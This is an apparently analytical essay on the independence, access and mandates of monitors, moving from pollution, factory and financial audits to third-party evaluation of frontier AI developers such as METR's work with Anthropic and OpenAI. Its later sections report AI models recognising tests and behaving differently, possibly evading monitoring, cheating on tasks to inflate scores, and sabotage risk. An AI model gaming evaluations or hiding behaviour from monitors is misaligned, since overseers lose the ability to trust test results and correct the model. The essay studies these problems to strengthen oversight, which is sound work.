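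The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The fall was clearest in water pollution and seems to have come mostly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think that the high readings were genuine.

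The researchers tested the four changes together because their sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

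Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the money and still take a side payment from the plant if nobody checked its readings. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient as long as plants chose whom to hire. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, and it suggests that anyone who adopts only the cheapest part of the package can't rely on the experiment as support.

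### Whether reputation is enough

Monitors often reply that their reputation keeps them honest, since a clean report from a firm known for selling them would be worthless. In the classic version of this argument, DeAngelo says that large audit firms have more clients to lose if a cover-up is exposed. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal seems to support this.

In the first year of the new system in Gujarat, auditors earned the same fee however accurate they were, and the rules set no penalty for wrong readings. They still reported more pollution from the start. More auditors wanted to join the scheme than it had room for, and they may have expected it to drop anyone whose readings failed the back-checks. If so, concern for their reputation was making them more honest. The fixed fee and the random assignment could also explain the change.

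But the same experiment shows that reputation can also reward false reporting, depending on who hires the auditor. Audit firms that were honest at plants under the new system sent in false readings from plants under the old one, although they risked their reputation and certification in both cases. Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors, so an auditor gained more from being known as lenient than from being known as accurate.

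Credit rating agencies are another hard case for the reputation argument, because their business depends on investors trusting them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

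Reputation also works only if failures become known and the monitor suffers for them. Arthur Andersen helped its client Waste Management hide accounting problems, yet it remained one of the world's leading auditors until its failure at Enron. It had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled that group on Enron. Eckstein and Shapira argue that the outside firms companies rely on for compliance work seldom face consequences when compliance fails.

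According to Moore and colleagues, research is inconclusive on whether large audit firms resist pressure better than small ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that reputation is a poor substitute for independence when the supervised party hires the monitor. Reputation may be more useful when an authority can compare monitors' work and decides who gets the next assignment.

### Who chooses and who pays

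Different parties can choose the monitor and pay it, which allows several arrangements. Each leaves the monitor with a different reason to please the supervised party.

| Arrangement | Example | The monitor's remaining reason to please the supervised party |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised party chooses and pays | Most financial audits | It could lose the client, future fees and sales of other services |
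| The supervised party proposes candidates and pays, but an authority selects | US Justice Department monitors | It needs other companies to propose it in future |
| An authority assigns the monitor and a central fund pays | The Gujarat experiment | It may accept a side payment or hope for other work |
| The supervised party admits the monitor, but outsiders pay | METR's evaluations of AI models | It needs access in future |

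Letting the supervised company choose its monitor has practical advantages. The company knows which specialists understand its business, and the authority doesn't need to run a selection process. Some accountants have argued that an auditor with consulting ties to a company is better equipped to audit it. Those ties plausibly help the auditor detect problems, but they also give it more to lose by reporting them.

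Under Justice Department guidance, a company that has to accept a monitor as part of a settlement proposes three candidates and the department chooses one, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024). The department can reject a weak candidate, but it considers only people the company was willing to propose. A lawyer who makes a living from monitorships therefore has to be acceptable to both companies and prosecutors.

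The company also pays the monitor, usually by the hour. According to a reform proposal quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships*, this arrangement causes frequent disputes over fees and both too much and too little enforcement. Too much enforcement is a different problem from the leniency that Short and Toffel describe. A monitor paid by the hour has a reason to keep finding more to investigate if the company can't easily dismiss it. The proposal would link pay to measurable results instead. That could work if the results are hard to fake, but it also gives the monitor a reason to report that the company has improved.

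According to Lawfare, McAllister thinks the government should create and run the process for selecting and approving third-party auditors. American lawmakers are moving in this direction for AI. CNBC (2026) reports that California has adopted a framework for "independent verification organisations" and a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would have the government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

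Every auditor in Gujarat's old system was licensed, but plants could still choose the most lenient ones. A registry of AI auditors can keep out incompetent firms, but it will do little to reduce auditors' dependence on client fees if AI companies can choose any firm on it and pay that firm directly.

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the policy group that devised the model and helped to draft the federal bill. He told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour. He sees this as a reason for government oversight. It is also a reason for the government, or some other body outside the companies, to control how evaluators are paid and assigned.

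A pooled fund can prevent a company from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee, provided that the company has no say in how the fund spends its money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies all pay into such a fund, on the grounds that philanthropic support has been too small and unpredictable. If contributions are voluntary, a company might still threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would need legislation.

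### AI evaluators in 2026

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own outside reviewers. There are few to choose from. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. The developers themselves carried out 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations in the study. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive funding from the companies whose models they test. The study could count only disclosed funding, so there may be other financial ties.

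METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on fees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR refuses fees for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

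METR relies on that co-operation for most of the assessments on its website. It lists 22, covering AI systems and companies' safety work, and labels 19 as partnerships. METR carried out the other three without any company's involvement, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release models for anyone to download. It can't test an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model unless the company gives it access.

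In the earlier comparison, *F* then stands for future access instead of future profit. A developer that disliked a report could refuse the next test or give METR less time for it. Either could damage METR's other research and make it harder to recruit staff or raise money. An evaluator might also soften a report for unselfish reasons, because it believes that keeping its access will allow it to catch something worse next year.

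Companies also depend somewhat on their evaluators, because dropping a respected one after a critical report would look bad for a company that had promised outside scrutiny. METR's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 are mildly reassuring. In June METR published its note revealing that OpenAI had required approval of its text, and in August it published a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded evaluator in November. This is some evidence that METR can embarrass OpenAI and keep its access, but it can't show whether METR has ever held back something worse.

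Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, raises more familiar concerns. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies also announced a business partnership in December 2025 and now operate a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard unless its joint business with Anthropic turned out to be insignificant.

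Anthropic defends the payment as a temporary measure. It says that the work is urgent, that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trials they would fund themselves. These points explain why Anthropic is paying a monitor, but not why the monitor should be a business partner.

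Accenture is large enough to survive without the evaluation fee, but the fee is only part of what it could lose. The people running its joint business with Anthropic have their own reasons to keep Anthropic happy, and the evaluation team will know that. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but an outsider would have trouble telling if it did.

Similar ties exist in the public ranking of AI models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of a conflict of interest when private firms evaluate models using secret test questions while doing business with the models' developers. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers but also makes favouritism harder to spot.

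The four organisations in OpenAI's November agreements don't all have the same relationship with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he seems to be right. Goodfire may do valuable research for OpenAI, but a relying party shouldn't count it as a monitor in the same sense as METR.

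The agreements also leave OpenAI much to grant or refuse later. Apollo Research's team will be inside the company for four months. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and METR has only a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a second assessment. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Starting with a trial period is sensible, but the evaluators will write their first reports while OpenAI decides how much access to give them next.

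OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because the evaluator still needs the company's permission to return.

Copying the Gujarat system would be difficult. An authority can assign evaluators at random only if there are enough qualified ones, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be even harder. A pollution reading can be checked against a second reading from the same chimney, but researchers told NPR that an AI model's test results are often little help in predicting how it will behave in other settings. Two competent evaluators could disagree about a model without either being lenient, so a bonus for agreement might just reward them for using the same methods.

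Other parts of the package don't require a precise measure of accuracy. An outside body could choose the evaluator, pay it from a fund, and bar firms that have other business with the developer. It could also fix the evaluator's access for several years in advance, so that one critical report would not endanger its access for the next test.

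## Settling what the monitor may see

Even a monitor with no financial tie to the supervised party can write a report that is accurate in every sentence but misleading if its mandate excludes the place where the violations occur. The deputies monitoring Epstein may have described the lobby accurately, but the allegations concerned what happened in the back office.

Suppose a company has four systems and lets a monitor examine three of them. The monitor notices and reports 90 per cent of the violations in those three. If violations are spread evenly across all four systems, *q*, the chance that the relying party learns of a violation, is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. If four-fifths of the violations are in the unexamined system, *q* falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The monitor is equally effective on the systems it examines in both cases, and a clean report would read the same.

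Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part examined in isolation. They point out that an AI model can do harm even if the company never releases it, so tests of the released products can't show that the company as a whole is safe.

### PwC's assessment of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about how it shared their data. The FTC's order required the company to maintain a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that in the two years to 11 February 2017 the company's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

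By then, Facebook knew of a serious misuse of its users' data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had run a personality quiz that collected data on the people who took it and on their Facebook friends, and had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, during the period covered by PwC's previous assessment, but Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, ten months into the new period.

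The redacted assessment that the FTC released shows that PwC tested whether Facebook's individual controls were working. But PwC took the list of controls from management's own description of the privacy programme, and its opinion was about whether Facebook was running that programme effectively.

A control can work as described and still miss a violation. For example, Facebook could require every app developer to accept its rules on data, and a developer could accept them but pass the data on anyway. An assessor who checked only for acceptance would find nothing wrong. Finding the violation would require checking what developers did with the data. The redactions make it hard to tell how closely PwC looked at this.

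The FTC changed the terms of Facebook's assessments when it settled new charges against the company in 2019. The assessor must now gather and test its own evidence, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.

### What a mandate has to fix

Relying on management is only one of the ways a mandate can fail. A complete mandate settles at least six things:

- Which systems the monitor may examine. At an AI company, these should include models that staff use but the public can't.
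- What period the report covers and how long its findings hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail.
- Which records the monitor may read, and whether it sees the originals or only summaries.
- Which people it may interview, who picks them, and whether they can speak without risking their jobs.
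- Which tools it may use, including whether it can run its own tests and search the company's data itself.
- Whether it may state publicly what the company refused to show it.

Unless the monitor may disclose what it did not see, a reader can't distinguish an area where it found no problems from one it never examined. This permission is also the easiest to grant, since a monitor can usually say that it did not see the incident log without revealing anything in the log.

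The kind of work a monitor does also limits what it can find. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes several kinds. An assessor can review the design of a developer's tests, but this won't catch mistakes in how the developer ran them. Running the tests again can catch them, provided that the assessor gets a nearly identical version of the model and the exact questions and scoring rules. But rerunning a badly designed test may produce the same wrong answer. An assessor using its own methods might find both design flaws and mistakes in running the tests.

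In the Forum's report, developers engage assessors at whatever "times and depths" are most likely to produce useful results. Developers know where a test would be informative, but they also have an interest in the result. A mandate that leaves timing and depth to them lets the supervised party decide which systems and periods the assessor's report will cover.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels depend on how much the auditor sees and how much it has to accept without checking.

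At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. It might report that a model failed to complete certain dangerous tasks in testing, but it couldn't conclude from this that the company is managing its risks well.

An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information than an AAL-1 auditor, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It can therefore assess how the company behaves as well as how its model performs. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

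The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AAL-3 auditor would take even less for granted. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company. This is a much stronger claim than having found no deception, because the auditor would need grounds for believing that no important system or record had been hidden from it.

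Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This could work, but if the company's own model wrote the summaries, the auditor would again be relying on the company it is auditing.

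Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, co-wrote the paper. Its levels are still a useful correction to reports that say only that an outsider "tested" a model. One weakness is that a single number combines breadth with independence of evidence, and an audit can have one without the other. PwC reviewed a privacy programme covering all of Facebook, but relied on management's description of it.

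### Two assessments of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR published two assessments that dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

The first appeared on 22 September and concerned Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic was about to release. METR (2026) had remote access to the model for 10 business days and set it five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its safety policy.

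Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) included METR's summary, which Anthropic had been able to edit. Anthropic reported there that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. "Consistent" is a weak claim here, because a model's performance on five tasks might be consistent with a company working either one and a half times or twice as fast.

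METR's second assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered unreleased models, including three that had finished training between July and October. But METR still lacked unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

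This time METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it was also very uncertain about this estimate.

These findings are closer to Anthropic's September statement than they first appear. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, slightly less than the doubling Anthropic said it had not seen. Applying the same 80 per cent to METR's range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times, so AI alone may or may not have doubled Anthropic's pace.

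### How much access mattered

The two assessments differed in timing and in the question they addressed, as well as in access. The earlier one focused on what a single model could do, while the later one measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then looked for the causes. The later assessment also used data that did not yet exist in September.

METR needed more than extra time to produce the second assessment. With another ten weeks of testing, it would have learned more about Opus 5.5, but not how well Anthropic's unreleased models scored or how much computing power was used to train them. METR needed the computing data to rule out an obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic's models were improving faster because the company was scaling up its training runs faster. METR is confident that this was not the cause.

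Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of access. Anthropic's model card for Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR calculated 1.9 using Anthropic's own index of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. The difference is small, and METR's margin of error, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's number. Even so, anyone who could see only the released models would have underestimated the pace.

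*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) provides the other comparison, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

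The public sentence may have been true, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to the line. The company, date and question were the same in both versions, so METR and the public differed only in their access. Using what it had seen, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' November report, saying that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

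Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that the more access reviewers have, the clearer a picture they can form, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has an interest in promoting Anthropic's programme for outside evaluators, but the report he was endorsing was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

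METR remained uncertain about some of its findings even with better access. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Its staff disagreed about what the evidence meant. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If the assessment had ended a few weeks earlier, METR might have reported something different about them. Outsiders can't easily assess these disagreements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

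Access probably explains most of what the November report could establish that the September report couldn't, especially about causes. It explains less of the difference between their main conclusions, which partly answered different questions and may not conflict.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot answer some questions by testing a finished model. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if future OpenAI models showed much less misbehavior, they might have improved or might have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR argued that telling these apart requires deep access to internal systems.

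Embedded evaluators are meant to have that access. Anthropic committed to the idea on 12 September and announced on 15 October that six METR staff were working on its premises. This arrangement is separate from the assessment that ended that month. According to Clubic, the six have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

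Anthropic withholds some information from evaluators, including customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators, who may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them, but each developer also has more reason to keep secrets from it.

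The exclusion for legal communications is standard, but it could cause trouble because companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers, which can bring parts of the investigation under privilege. A mandate can reduce this problem by giving the evaluator the underlying facts, such as logs and the names of those involved, but not the legal advice.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates particular questions with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give it, and publishes only with the company's consent. The middle tier gives more access and freedom to publish, subject to redactions. The top tier, which only METR has, adds access close to an employee's. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

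SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic is directly paying Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, to attack Anthropic's models in simulations, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic had called Accenture its first embedded evaluator, but in October only METR had the near-employee access that the term implies. Readers of a report from any of these organisations need to know which tier the organisation was in.

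Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there by Anthropic's consent.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often choose which of its staff the evaluators speak to. If it does, evaluators might see every document they ask for but never meet the person who knows which document matters.

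### Whether employees can talk

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A company spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

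Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him, Korbak and outside parties. He feared that this would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI disputed the two men's characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts with them, and still considered close collaboration with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work.

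Both accounts could be true, since an employee who gives an evaluator confidential information may be helping a safety review while breaking company policy. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the men shared and what they had permission to share, and the public statements leave both unclear. OpenAI later agreed to admit outside evaluators on terms it had negotiated, but those agreements don't show how it treats employees who talk to evaluators outside those terms.

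Whichever account is right, an employee who doesn't know what the rules allow has good reason to say nothing, and the evaluator may never learn there was something to ask about. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues partly addresses this problem. A written rule, agreed before the work starts, would be a firmer safeguard. It would list what employees may tell the evaluator without asking a manager and forbid the company to punish them for sharing it.

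## Collecting evidence that has not been prepared for the inspection

Even with full access and staff who are willing to talk, a monitor may see only what the supervised party has arranged. A factory manager who knows the date of an inspection can unlock the fire exits that morning, tell workers what to say about their hours and hand over a false set of payroll records.

Staging lowers the detection probability *d*, and the monitor usually can't tell by how much. Suppose a factory locks its fire exits on 200 of its 250 working days. An inspector who arrives on a random working day has an 80 per cent chance of finding them locked. If the factory knows the date in advance, the chance may be close to zero, however careful the inspector is.

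### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. The *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, compiled by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, cites a federal report which found that the building had no fire alarms, that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked and that grids covered the windows.

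Social Accountability International (SAI), a nonprofit, created the standard but leaves inspections to certifiers. RINA, an Italian certifier, issued this certificate without visiting the factory. It had subcontracted the audits to another firm, RI&CA, which carried them out in June and July.

Survivors of the Ali Enterprises factory fire said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. Aleem Ahmed, who worked at the factory for five years, says in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* that fire extinguishers were there only on the days auditors visited. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, SAI's own report on the disaster said the auditors had missed falsified documents and could not enter parts of the factory.

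The survivors were seeking compensation, and SAI had called RINA "solely responsible" for decisions at the factory, so both had an interest in portraying the audits as bad. But their accounts support each other. An auditor who can't enter part of a building knows the inspection is incomplete, even without detecting any deception.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited and no longer did by the time of the fire, about two months later. This could be partly true even if the workers are right that managers put out extinguishers for each visit, since the auditors would have seen them in place. But buyers relied on the certificate as a guide to conditions on ordinary days. Outsiders can't check what the auditors recorded because, according to Just Style, RINA says it can't release the report for legal reasons.

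The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had also relied on audits. In a statement published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". Repeated audits can lead a factory to fix its problems, but its managers also learn what auditors look for.

A Karachi court later treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. But locked exits would have trapped the workers however the fire started.

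### Which auditors record more violations

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest factory-auditing companies carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and shared its records on condition of anonymity. Its auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The count covered only rules that the company said it applied the same way everywhere, such as those on child labour, pay, working hours and safety.

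Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams, because any auditor would find more problems in a worse factory. They adjusted for the year, the size of the team, the number of earlier audits and several other factors. The company said it assigned auditors based on their languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, it wasn't deliberately sending its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

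| Feature of the audit | Average difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 0.4 more |
| One extra training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

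Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less. Having a graduate degree made no clear difference.

Some of these traits may help auditors see through staging. The company's courses taught auditors to spot manipulated payrolls, and experienced auditors learned to detect child labour even when the children were absent on the day of the audit. Auditors told the researchers that female workers, who made up most of the workforce in many factories, spoke more openly to female auditors. These explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm them.

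The differences are modest. If the effects are additive, a buyer that paid for the audit and sent a new, mixed-gender team could expect about 1.3 more recorded violations than if the factory paid and an all-male team included a returning auditor. The study had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so it can't show whether the more lenient teams missed violations or left them out of their reports. Violations that a factory hid from every team don't appear in the data.

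The weak result for surprise visits is unexpected, because an announced audit gave a factory several weeks to prepare. But when Short and colleagues excluded the first recorded audit of each factory, unannounced visits yielded about 8 per cent more violations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Advance notice may be more useful to managers who have already been through an audit, but this is only a guess, since the researchers ran that analysis to check their other results.

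Auditors also recorded fewer violations at each successive audit, with 2.8 fewer at the fourth than at the first after adjustment for the other factors. Some factories had presumably improved, but others may have become better at hiding problems, and the counts don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run their full emissions controls during laboratory tests and reduce them on the road. American regulators tested cars for harmful exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure.

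More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because each would have given it the same signs that the car was being tested. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagen diesels and a BMW and drove them on public roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other roughly 5 to 20 times.

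The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor ordinary driving could easily explain the Volkswagens' results. But the researchers had not found the cause of the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. Regulators tested the cars again, found that emissions were still too high and refused to approve the next year's models until the company explained why. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results.

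Traffic, hills and weather make road-test readings vary, so a small excess in emissions is harder to prove on the road than in a laboratory. Volkswagen's excess was large enough to stand out despite this variation.

### AI models that can tell a test from real use

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It makes tests less reliable if the model also behaves differently when it detects one. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this in emissions tests, but an AI model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

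The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. Such counts can be too low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

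Researchers can also give a model a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it which are which. When Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. This method measures only whether a model can spot a test. To find out whether spotting one changes its behaviour, researchers have to compare how it behaves on similar tasks with and without the signs of a test.

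By 2026, evaluation awareness was affecting evaluators' conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and agreed that the risk was very low. Its main criticism was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its summary contains no estimate of how much evaluation awareness had distorted the results.

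Researchers disagree about how bad the problem has become. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Both could be right, since a model can recognise tests without having such goals. But if Selsam is right, future tests will provide weaker support for conclusions like Mallen's.

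A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise the test. Suppose a test would expose 80 per cent of models with a dangerous tendency if none of them could recognise it. If half of those models recognise the test and behave well, it exposes only 40 per cent. A reader who began with a 30 per cent estimate that a model had the tendency would lower it to about 8 per cent after a clean result from the unrecognised test, but only to about 20 per cent after a clean result from the recognisable one.

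Bad behaviour in a test is usually still informative, but it can overstate the danger if the model misbehaves only because the scenario reads like fiction.

A model can also distort a measurement by cheating on the task. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers the higher figure outside the range in which its test is reliable. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would not know how much it depended on the scoring rule.

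### Answers the monitor cannot check

Evaluators often have to ask a developer about things they can't test, such as how it trained a model. In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that might make its written reasoning misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first said that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

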